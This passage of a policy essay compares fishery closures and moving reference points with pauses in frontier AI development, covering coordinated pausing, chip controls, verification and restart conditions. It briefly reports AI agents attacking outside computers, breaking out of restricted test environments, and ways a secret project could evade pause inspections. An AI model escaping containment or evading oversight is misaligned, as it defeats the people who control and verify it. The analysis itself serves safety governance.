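The fleet's quota for the 2020–21 season was about 20,000 tonnes, or roughly 35 million crabs, less than 0.5 per cent of the number that disappeared. That comparison understates the effect of fishing, because boats keep only large males and trawlers kill other crabs by accident. Managers had raised the quota by about a third for that season without yet knowing how many crabs had died, because the pandemic had cancelled the 2020 survey. The higher quota probably removed some of the surviving males when their loss would most harm the stock.

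The closure came about three years after the heatwave, too late to prevent the collapse, however much fishing had added to the risk. Alaska reopened the fishery in October 2024 with about a tenth of the 2020–21 quota and roughly doubled that the following season. The water had cooled again by then, so the partial recovery is only weak evidence that the closure worked.

### A closure that worked: North Sea herring

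North Sea herring had a much better chance of recovering, because fishing was the main thing killing them. By the mid-1970s, fleets were taking more than half of the adult fish in a typical year, and large numbers of juveniles. Taking half the adults in a year corresponds to a fishing mortality rate of about 0.7. If natural causes added 0.2, fishing accounted for about 78 per cent of adult mortality.

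Managers closed the North Sea herring fishery in 1977 and reopened it in stages from 1981. The spawning stock passed a million tonnes by the late 1980s, and boats still fish it. Coastal states had just extended their fishing limits to 200 nautical miles, so they could enforce the closure across most of the stock's range. The surviving fish could also still produce large numbers of young. Some biologists partly credit ocean currents that carried more larvae to good nursery areas.

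A recovery after a closure can also be misleading. On Georges Bank, off New England, yellowtail flounder collapsed in the 1990s and recovered in the 2000s, and a review credited coordinated US and Canadian management. The stock was already falling again when the review appeared, and it collapsed in the 2010s despite low fishing pressure. Hansell and colleagues (2025) concluded that fishing probably caused the original depletion and that warmer water near the seabed has limited the recovery since (summarized in New England Fishery Management Council, *Key Literature Related to Dynamic Reference Points*, 2026).

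### A correct trigger and an effective one

| Closure | Fishing's share of the hazard beforehand | What happened to the stock |
|---|---|---|
| North Sea herring, 1977 | About 78%, with an assumed natural death rate | Recovered within about a decade |
| Gulf cod, 1993 | Up to 67% | Stopped falling and grew slightly |
| Pacific sardine, 2015 | About 9% to 16% | Rose and fell sharply, and is now far below the cutoff |
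| Gulf cod, 2009 | About 6% | Fell by two thirds in 14 years |
| Snow crab, 2022 | Probably very small during the heatwave | Partly recovered after the water cooled |

Five closures are too few to prove a rule, and they aren't a random sample. The two cod closures are the most informative pair because they involved the same stock and the same response. Both stopped most of the fishing, but the 1993 closure removed a much larger share of the total hazard.

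All these cases use the size of the stock as the indicator. The stock shrinks whatever is killing the fish, but a closure reduces only deaths from fishing. A trigger is correct if the stock is below the threshold when managers act, and effective if their action then makes enough difference to the stock. The sardine and cod triggers were correct, and better surveys would not have made the closures more effective.

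Managers can test a closure in advance by running the stock model with the catch set to zero. If the simulated stock recovers, the closure has a good chance of working. If it keeps falling, they need a different response or an earlier trigger. They should repeat the test regularly because fishing's share can change. In the Gulf, it dropped from as much as two thirds to about 6 per cent in 16 years.

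Canadian law doesn't require this test before a limit takes effect. It does require a rebuilding plan once a covered stock falls to its limit, and the plan must take environmental conditions into account, according to the text of the law in Marentette, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Proceedings of the Limit Reference Points and the Fish Stocks Provisions*. For Gulf cod, the 2024 assessment estimated a zero chance that the stock would rise above its limit by 2028, even without fishing. A plan that only restricts fishing would therefore almost certainly fail. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Response 2025/009* (2025) found that another Atlantic cod stock would also probably decline with no catch.

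### What a weak closure is still worth

Managers may still have good reason to keep these fisheries closed. When a stock's gains and losses are nearly equal, even a small share of the losses can decide whether it grows or shrinks. Suppose natural causes remove 50 per cent of a stock's weight each year, boats remove 5 per cent, and growth and young fish add 53 per cent. Fishing causes only 9 per cent of the losses, but the stock shrinks by 2 per cent a year with fishing and grows by 3 per cent without it. After ten years, 100 tonnes of fish would become 82 tonnes with fishing or 134 without.

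Ending fishing could slow the decline of Gulf cod but not reverse it. From 2001 to 2017 the stock lost an average of about 7,000 tonnes a year before counting any catch. Boats landed an average of about 2,300 tonnes a year from 2004 to 2008, which increased the yearly loss by about a third. The decline slowed after 2009, from about 10 per cent a year to 4 per cent, but sped up again from 2016 even though there was almost no fishing.

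The sardine closure has a clearer purpose. The Oregon Department of Fish and Wildlife supports it so that enough sardines remain to benefit when ocean conditions improve, though it doesn't think fishing is the main thing holding back the stock. The 2020 generation showed how quickly a small stock can produce many young. If boats had already caught many of the adults, there might have been fewer young fish to benefit from a good year.

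A closure of this kind is insurance, and managers have to weigh the lost fishing against a smaller benefit than a full recovery. The sardine closure has lasted more than a decade and may continue even after the stock passes the 150,000-tonne cutoff. In the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Joint Meeting to Review Management Provisions for Pacific Sardine* (2026), industry advisers warned that the catches the formula allows just above the cutoff might be too small to manage. They thought the fishery might in practice stay closed until the stock reached 300,000 or 400,000 tonnes. At the current fishing rate, and with all US sardines counted together, a stock of 300,000 tonnes would allow a catch of about 27,000 tonnes.

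### Reference points that move with the environment

When the sea becomes less productive, a stock may be unable to reach a fixed limit even if nobody fishes it. Some scientists therefore propose dynamic reference points, which they recalculate as conditions change. A common method estimates how large the stock would be today if nobody had ever fished it, given the conditions the fish experienced. Managers then set the limit as a fraction of that estimate.

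The earlier example stock had a limit of 200 tonnes, a fifth of its unfished size of 1,000 tonnes. If the water warms and the unfished size drops to 400 tonnes, the dynamic limit is 80 tonnes. A stock of 150 tonnes is then below the fixed limit but above the dynamic one, so the fishery closes only under the fixed limit.

Comparing the stock with 1,000 tonnes shows how much it has declined from all causes, while comparing it with 400 tonnes shows how much of the decline came from fishing. The dynamic figure is therefore useful for checking whether a closure would be effective, but it is a poor measure of whether the stock is safe, since 150 tonnes of fish may be dangerously few whatever reduced them. Berger (2019), in the NEFMC collection, recommends looking at both. Across 18 stocks of bottom-dwelling fish on the US west coast, he found that the two methods usually differed by less than 10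 per cent, though in one case the gap was 72 per cent.

Critics worry that moving the limit excuses a stock's decline. Klaer and colleagues (2015) ask whether scientists who accept that conditions have changed are "letting managers off the hook", because blame for the low stock shifts from fishing to the environment. They want scientists to score the evidence before accepting such a change. The score would depend on how clearly a measure such as the number of young fish has changed, how good the data are, whether the model's assumptions could have produced the change, and whether independent research supports a cause.

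Turcotte and colleagues (2026) found that dynamic estimates of how large the Gulf cod stock would be without fishing fell sharply after 1990, so a limit based on them would have fallen along with the actual stock and made it look healthier than it was. Canadian scientists instead raised the fixed limit from 80,000 tonnes to 210,000.

For sardines, the method used to set the threshold could change the stock's legal status. US managers consider the stock overfished, and in need of a rebuilding plan, when it falls below 50,000 tonnes. This minimum is separate from the 150,000-tonne cutoff. At the July 2026 meeting, scientists considered replacing it with 20 per cent of the unfished stock. That formula gave about 84,000 tonnes in a 2016 analysis but only 22,000 to 25,000 with the 2024 and 2025 assessments. The latest stock estimate is 30,158 tonnes, so sardines would still count as overfished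 under the 2016 figure but not under the newer ones.

There is a better case for lowering the fishing rate when environmental conditions are bad, because this gives the fish more protection, than for lowering the minimum stock size, which gives them less. Morgan and colleagues (2014) studied three Canadian cod stocks and found that, in bad periods, two of them grew very little or shrank even without fishing. Fishing rates that were safe in good periods were generally unsustainable in bad ones.

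Simulations offer limited support for going further. Bessell-Browne and colleagues (2022) found that dynamic rules for Australian stocks tended to allow larger catches but sometimes left fewer fish. Szuwalski and colleagues (2023) tested climate-adjusted targets on Bering Sea snow crab and a global set of fisheries. Compared with the old targets, the adjusted ones produced slightly larger catches but left far fewer animals in the sea, especially where warming did the most harm.

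The scientists at the July meeting recommended keeping a fixed minimum for sardines for now, perhaps raised to 65,000 tonnes to include the southern fish. They would consider a threshold that moves with ocean conditions after a fuller assessment in 2028, but only with a fixed floor and ceiling. They also advised keeping an upper bound high enough to let the stock rebuild quickly when conditions improve. The council's management team wanted to leave the 150,000-tonne cutoff for the main fishery unchanged.

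## AI risk that one developer's pause does not reach

The sardine and cod closures did little to help the fish because most of the deaths had other causes. A pause at one AI company can fall short for the same reason. The main risks outside a typical pause come from other developers, weights people have already downloaded, models customers already use, and models the company's own staff use.

### Which stop covers which source

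A company can stop releasing models, using them internally or training them. Governments can also restrict the supply of chips.

| Source of risk | Stop release | Stop internal use | Stop training | Stop chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other developers | Only if they stop too | Only if they stop too | Only if they stop too | Yes, but slowly |
| Weights already released | No | No | No | Slightly, by limiting the chips that run them |
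| Models customers already use | Only if the company also withdraws access | No | No | Slightly |
| The company's internal use | No | Yes | Only by preventing newer models | Slowly |

Other developers are close behind the leader. Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated network attack as Mythos, though less often. Anthropic's decision therefore kept the stronger model from the public without confining the capability to one company. Chinese developers have less equipment, and William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

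Models with open weights trail the leading models by six to eight months, according to the September proposal on breakout time. If a company finds a dangerous capability in January and withholds the model, an open model might have the same capability by September. Defenders could use those months to fix software or tighten checks on laboratory supplies, but nobody can recall an open model once it is released. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates the release of autonomous models as almost impossible to reverse.

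Models already in use can also become more capable without new training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares rules based on training compute and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference (running a finished model). In its example, a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. If training stopped, customers could still get more from an old model by using more computation on each task.

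A ban on release does not stop a company's own staff and agents from using the model. OpenAI's September pause was broader than a release ban. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company restarted both reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October. Anthropic has a narrower rule for internal use. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

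*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a way for governments to restrict training and internal use together. Its simplest option is to require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for building new models. Inspectors would need to check where the computing power goes. The rule would not address misuse by those customers, and could increase it by giving them more computing power.

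### An example with three developers

Suppose three developers each have a 1 per cent chance a month of causing a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30 per cent. If one developer stops completely and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21 per cent.

The benefit of a pause depends on which developer stops and how the others respond. In every row of the table, the probability would be about 30 per cent if nobody stopped.

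| Situation | Probability over a year after one developer stops |
|---|---|
| Each developer carries 1% a month | 21% |
| One carries 2.4% and the others 0.3% each, and the riskiest stops | 7% |
| The same developers, but one of the safer ones stops | 28% |
| Each carries 1%, and the other two rise to 1.25% | 26% |
| Each carries 1%, and the other two rise to 1.5% | 30% |
| Each carries 1%, and the other two rise to 2% | 38% |

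One developer's pause therefore reduces the total hazard unless the other two each become at least 50 per cent more dangerous. With more developers, a smaller increase at each would cancel the benefit. If five developers carried equal shares of the hazard, one pause would remove a fifth of it, and a 25 per cent increase at each of the other four would cancel that reduction.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The leader may account for most of the hazard, because only its model can do the worst damage. A less capable rival may account for more if its safeguards are much weaker. A careful leader that pauses could then resemble the safer developer in the third row.

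The leading developer's share of the risk can also change during a pause. If the leader reaches a dangerous capability four months before its rivals, pausing at first removes all the risk from that capability, except the risk that someone steals the model. Once two equally risky rivals catch up, the pause removes only a third of the risk. A lone pause benefits everyone else most while the leader is well ahead, which is also when the leader has the most commercial advantage to lose.

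How much of the risk shifts to other developers also depends on the kind of harm. If a company withdraws a model because it helps people make weapons, users can switch to a rival that offers the same help. If the danger is that the company's own agents will attack outside computers, as OpenAI's did in July, stopping those agents removes the danger. It would return only if a competitor ran more agents of its own or ran them less carefully.

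### Whether a lone pause is worth making

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, argues that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier while leaving the world no safer. It also argues that investors are an obstacle to pausing. By one estimate it cites, Anthropic signed compute deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and much of that spending makes sense only if development continues quickly.

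Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back, unlike the scientists who agreed on precautions for early DNA research at the Asilomar conference in 1975. For example, Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) makes a more moderate version of the case. It says that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause because it mainly changes who is in front.

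"No safer" is too strong as a general claim, since in the example it is true only if the other developers' hazard rises by half. Pauses have mostly lasted weeks, so a loss of years of work also seems unlikely. The objection is much stronger against a stop of a year or more, because rivals would have time to overtake the paused developer and customers would have a reason to leave.

Supporters of a unilateral pause expect it to influence others. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants individual countries, above all the United States, to pause now. It accepts that no country or company will give up its advantage for long unless others do the same, so it sees a unilateral pause as a way to start a global one. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that an American pause might make China more interested in joining.

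A pause can also produce evidence that other developers can use. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions, which protect any company that installs them. The pause was only partly responsible for this result, because OpenAI could have run the same exercise without stopping its training.

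### What rivals did in autumn 2026

The autumn pauses are a weak test of whether one company's restraint leads others to follow. No rival appears to have stopped training in response to OpenAI's September pause, which lasted only 11 days. Altman had already agreed with Amodei that month that the industry needed to slow down, but agreeing did not require OpenAI to give anything up.

When Amodei announced Anthropic's pretraining delay on 30 November, OpenAI responded within hours with a policy proposal but apparently no delay of its own. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes the proposal as a flexible limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The Chinese version, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, adds that OpenAI would track progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that laboratories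 calculate perplexity differently, which makes it a poor basis for a shared threshold. The company also did not specify what governments should do or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train models, so a slowdown would probably reduce its orders.

Anthropic's rivals therefore used some of the same language but did not match its delay. There is no clear sign that they sped up because of the delay, and a few weeks would be too short to tell. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had continued smaller research runs and that these would make up some of the lost time.

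### Coordinated pausing

A tripwire can cover more of the risk if one developer's test result also stops the others. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, set out such a scheme in five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models too.
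4. The developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards, with outside help if necessary.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Under the scheme, the pause covers training, release and the publication of related research. Developers must also restrict access to similar models that customers already use, a step that most company pauses have not included. They can do this only if they have kept the weights private, so members would have to agree not to publish the weights of frontier models.

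Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer stop.

| Version | Why a developer would stop | Who tests the models | Who checks that it has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Developers or outsiders | Nobody formally, so the public relies on whistleblowers |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | An outside auditor | The other developers |
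| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | The law | An outside auditor | A regulator |

They think the mutual auditor best balances usefulness with what companies might accept, and they eventually want a legal requirement. Under either kind of contract, a company could still pay the penalty and continue.

In every version, somebody has to verify that each developer runs the tests and stops the right work. Verifying this requires a definition of a "similar" model, which Alaga and Schuett leave to later research. The auditor must also confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. In 2023, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that differed from the one outsiders had tested. An auditor could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights before and after release, but would have to test the model again after every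 update.

Requiring all developers to pause when one raises an alarm also makes false alarms more disruptive. If each of three developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, there is a 27 per cent chance each year that a false alarm will stop all three. A company that has fallen behind might want to cause a pause so that it can catch up, and a leader might want one to hold back its rivals. Publishing the tests and protecting whistleblowers would make such abuse harder.

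Competition law is the most immediate obstacle to a joint pause. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and the Sherman Act in the United States restrict agreements that reduce competition, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could make commitments separately, without discussing them, or let an auditor relay the warnings. The legal question was still open three years later, when OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News. A legally required pause would largely avoid this problem.

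### Anthropic's collective option

Coordinated pausing begins with a failed test, whereas Anthropic's June 2026 proposal concerns the systems that would make any joint pause credible. The company wants the world to be able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. It says this would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

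Anthropic says it "expects" it would join under those conditions. It adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but it specifies none of the three, so the proposal is not yet a tripwire. Critics doubt that it was meant to become one. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, told Outlook Business that Anthropic was promoting an option it had no plan to use. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for its stock market listing days earlier. These doubts are about whether Anthropic would pause, and the two conditions could be right whatever its motives.

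The conditions are hard to meet because AI training is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment with many other purposes. Anthropic cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, as evidence that rivals can check on each other. But it also says such arrangements took decades to build.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that the United States and China give each other's inspectors broad physical access to their AI companies and permission to read the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. The inspectors could then check compliance with detailed rules that can't be verified by counting chips, such as a ban on unsupervised AI research by AI agents. But the companies would have to show their most valuable secrets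 to a foreign competitor's government, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been reluctant to open all of theirs even to independent evaluators at home.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country could do banned research on a small secret cluster, then use the results in a larger training run. Inspectors monitoring declared chips would not catch the research, and many experiments need far fewer chips than a full training run.

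The risk from hidden work grows if countries keep adding chips during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China and finds that as computing power grows, a secret project catches up with the most advanced existing models sooner, even if everyone else complies. The agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to cheating. Suppose a secret project would need 12 months at the start of the pause to train a model ahead of everyone else's. With twice as many chips, it might need only six, and inspectors who take nine months to find it would be too late.

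### Chips that cannot train new models

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" to deal with that growth. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models efficiently but lack operations that training needs. As the new chips became available, governments would phase out the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race. The economist Barry Eichengreen summarised the plan in Mint with Fithian and Holliday.

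The plan relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors. A handful of governments could therefore stop production, which would affect every developer that needs new chips, including any that refused to join.

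Governments would have to verify four things:

- No factory is making chips that can train frontier models.
- Owners have registered nearly all the training-capable chips that already exist.
- Nobody is using the registered chips for forbidden training.
- People can't adapt the inference-only chips for training.

*The Closing Window* concludes that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those that companies have already sold. Fithian answers that large purchases leave a long paper trail, partly because a business that hides them from the tax authorities gives up large deductions. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra, and a cheat would also have to pass off a similar number as doing ordinary work for that long.

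That protection weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the number of chips needed to match Astra halved every year, it would fall from 100,000 to about 3,000 in five years. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that a secret factory could not produce frontier chips today, but might become feasible if simpler chips were enough. Eichengreen and his colleagues therefore say the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training efficiency improves.

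Inference-only chips might also help a developer cheat on a pause. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into running the model's attempts, so a developer could run those on the permitted chips and hide only the smaller number of chips it needs to update the weights. Holliday says the inference-only chips could be set up to run only approved models. If that restriction held, it would block this route, since every update produces a model that no regulator has approved. It would also make dangerous open models harder to run on a large scale as older chips wore out.

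*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes controlling what chips do instead of banning chips that can train AI models. Its tools include built-in limits on the number of operations, licences that authorise a chip to run, and a global register of owners. This would leave more room for permitted research, but inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had tampered with the controls. Several of the hardware controls aren't ready to use.

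A chip-based pause leaves existing models running. This is its main economic attraction, but also its main gap, because those models still carry risk. Suppose that 0.4 points of each developer's 1 per cent monthly hazard come from models already in use and the rest from training new ones. If all three developers stopped training, the yearly probability would fall from 30 per cent to about 13 per cent, compared with 21 per cent if one developer stopped everything. However, 40 per cent of the original hazard would remain.

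The plan also assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has done so. The Washington Free Beacon article *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses the history of nuclear weapons to argue that treaties can't secure such a pause. Five recognised states had the bomb when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, four more have acquired it since, and the article credits American military protection with persuading most allies not to build one. Eichengreen and his colleagues see the same history as a reason to try for a treaty. Four new nuclear states in more than fifty years is few enough to support their view, but a similar record would be a poor result for AI if a single defector could train a dangerous model and publish its weights.

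## How long to stop and when to restart

Even a pause that covers every developer achieves little if they all restart with the same models and the same safeguards. The condition for restarting is supposed to prevent this. Developers can agree to restart on a fixed date, once somebody has shown that a safeguard works, or once the estimated risk has fallen far enough.

### Three reopening conditions

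A fixed date is the easiest restart condition to enforce, but it doesn't take into account how the repair is going. Suppose a developer pauses for six months because its agents keep escaping from their test environments, without knowing how long the fix will take. If it takes three months, the pause is three months too long, and if it takes twelve, the developer restarts with the fault still there. Still, a company may be more willing to stop if it knows when the stop will end.

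A safeguard condition, such as the agreed safety thresholds that Alaga and Schuett propose, makes the length of a pause depend on how long the safety work takes. Such a condition requires a test that the developer can fail. OpenAI named no such test for its September 2026 pause, and Anthropic named none for its pretraining delay. thezvi similarly complains that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely but doesn't explain how he would find out.

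A condition based on estimated risk can account for things that a safeguard test misses, such as a rise in the number of attackers. But an estimate can also fall because analysts changed their method while the danger stayed the same. Canada's northern cod fishery reopened after such a change.

### Northern cod

Northern cod, which live off Newfoundland and Labrador, are a separate stock from the Gulf of St Lawrence cod. Boats caught 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock shrank by more than 90 per cent in the early 1990s, and Canada declared a moratorium in 1992. Fishing never stopped completely. The government allowed a small inshore fishery from 1998 to 2002, closed it in 2003, and has allowed another since 2006. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024), boats landed 12,998 tonnes in 2023, when the moratorium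 was still officially in force.

In October 2023, government scientists revised the limit reference point for northern cod, the stock size below which Canada places a stock in the "Critical Zone". Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) explains that the scientists extended their model's start from 1983 back to 1954, using old landings and tagging records, and added surveys of juvenile cod. This let them estimate how the number of young fish depends on the size of the spawning stock, and from that the stock size that would give maximum sustainable yield. They set the limit at 40 per cent of that size, in line with Canadian guidelines.

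Their estimates of the stock since 1983 hardly changed, but the old limit was roughly 40 per cent higher than the new one. Under the new limit, the stock had been out of the Critical Zone since 2016. In March 2024 the scientists estimated the spawning stock at 342,000 tonnes, 1.2 times the new limit, with a 22 per cent chance that it was below that limit. Under the old limit it would still have been in the Critical Zone. On 26 June the Government of Canada (2024) announced the end of the moratorium and a commercial catch limit of 18,000 tonnes.

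#### Correction or evasion

There is a fairly good case that the new limit was a correction. The scientists had new data, published their reasons and followed existing guidelines. In *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023), the conservation group Oceans North also traced the better outlook to the newly included data. Canadian scientists raised the limit for Gulf cod, so their revisions don't always favour fishing.

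There are also reasons to be suspicious of the new limit. The fish harvesters' union had pressed for years for changes to the model and the limit, according to FFAW-Unifor's *Turning the Tide* (2023). The new limit also tends to fall when more cod die of natural causes, because a higher death rate lowers the estimated stock size that would give maximum sustainable yield, so the same number of fish looks healthier. The scientists themselves warned about this. In October 2023 they put the 2021 stock at 1.16 times the limit, and five months later, with newer data, they revised that to 1.53 times.

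The reopening is harder to defend than the revision. The March assessment found that even with no catch, the stock had a less than even chance of growing by 2027. Canada also had not yet set a target, an upper reference point or a maximum fishing rate for this stock, so it reopened the fishery with a limit but no agreed margin above it. If the government had required 95 per cent confidence that the stock was above its limit, the estimate would have had to be about 1.6 times the limit under the ICES buffer formula. CBC's *DFO releases 'optimistic' northern cod stock assessment* reports that the next assessment, in April 2025, put the stock at about twice the limit, with a more than 99 per cent chance of being above it. Requiring that margin would have delayed the reopening by about a year.

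The 2024 estimate of the cod stock may have been too low. The 2023 survey started up to four weeks early, when more of the cod than usual were probably too close to shore for it to detect. The 2025 figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the stock nearly doubled in a year.

The decision probably made little difference to the cod. Fishing caused only about 3 per cent of their deaths in 2023, and the March projections showed that adding 5,000 tonnes to the catch would raise the stock's chance of being in the Critical Zone in 2027 by at most about two percentage points. The government had other reasons to reopen the fishery, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) names coastal communities as the main beneficiaries. The new limit therefore looks like a real correction that made a largely political decision easier to justify.

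Moving a threshold is a correction if people would have accepted the same kind of evidence for moving it the other way, but an evasion if they wanted to restart first and then looked for a threshold that allowed it. Outsiders can rarely see motives, but they can ask a developer to publish its results under both the old and new thresholds and to have people who gain nothing from a restart review the change. A stricter rule would apply a revised threshold only to the next model, so nobody could restart a stopped project by redefining the threshold that stopped it.

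### What a pause removes

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to show which dangers a pause in AI development can remove.

State hazard is the danger from using a model of a given capability. It accumulates every month, whether or not anyone is building a new model. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It accumulates with each gain in capability, and advancing more slowly doesn't by itself reduce it.

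Pausing development removes only the step hazard, and only while the pause lasts. The state hazard continues because customers and staff are still using the current model. To reduce that too, a developer would have to restrict use of the model, as OpenAI partly did in September 2026 when it stopped internal use of its most capable models.

Suppose the current model has a state hazard of 0.2 per cent a month, and advancing to the next one carries a 6 per cent risk. If the developer pauses for six months, learns nothing and then advances, the pause adds about 1.2 percentage points, for a total risk of about 7.2 per cent. If safety research during the pause halves the risk of advancing, the total is about 4.2 per cent. On this accounting, a pause that doesn't reduce the risk of advancing is worse than no pause if the developer eventually advances.

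A pause has to leave room for safety research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith considers this one of the trickiest parts of designing a pause. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The AI Futures Project expects most research to advance both safety and capability, which would make it hard for a regulator to permit safety research while banning capability research.

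### Gan's ceiling and deadline

Gan, an economist, asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe and to limit how late any new capability may arrive. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The limit on delay is there because a rival could take the lead if the delay were too long.

Gan's main scenario runs from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering to the point when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. This takes 18 months at full speed. The regulator can add up to 12 months of delay, so the whole period can last up to 30 months. The maximum hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, which corresponds to a 4.8 per cent chance of catastrophe in a month.

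The minimum time for safety research follows in three steps:

1. Without any safety research, using the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. A hazard is a rate, so it can be above 1. This one would mean a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe within a month.
2. To bring that hazard down to the ceiling, researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times, since 2 multiplied by itself 5.8 times is about 57.
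3. If all compute goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole task takes about 17 months.

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take 17 months, which is less than 30, so a rule might be able to keep both promises. If it is less than 57 per cent as productive, the halvings alone take more than 30 months and no rule can keep both.

The developer also needs compute to build the final model. Gan proposes that it use all its compute for safety research for the first 12 months, then follow the original development path a year late. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so by then the developer has four times as much. It can develop at the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

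This plan meets both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the main full-speed scenario. Customers get no service for 30 months but lose 13 per cent of the five-year value. The loss is this small because most of the value comes later, when models are better and compute is more plentiful. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning is enough and customers lose 4.1 per cent.

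#### How far to trust the numbers

The inputs are judgements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 per cent risk at full speed and an estimate that strict regulation could lower that risk to 40 per cent. Gan chose a value for the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, to reproduce the 40 per cent figure. Other forecasts of the risk are much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent.

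The plan also depends on early safety research continuing to protect later models. In a version of the scenario with only state hazard, if half of the knowledge from that early research becomes useless as capability rises, the plan needs safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. The model leaves out whether developers would obey the rule and how rivals would respond.

A monthly ceiling doesn't limit the total risk either. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's plan is much less risky because its hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. A regulator that sets a monthly ceiling should therefore also limit the total risk over the whole period.

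#### When to pause

In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start. If the developer moves its research compute to safety for that year, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent. In about the last of the 18 months, the same kind of pause adds risk, because the model already in use is dangerous and little development remains that could benefit from the new safety knowledge.

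The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the slowdown for later, when more capable AI could help with safety research. Gan tests a version of this idea in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost. Under these assumptions, the best time to start a pause moves to about nine months in, but pausing then lowers the risk by 48 percentage points, only three more than pausing at the start. If these numbers are roughly right, pausing too early is a much smaller mistake than pausing too late.

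### Compute that builds up during a pause

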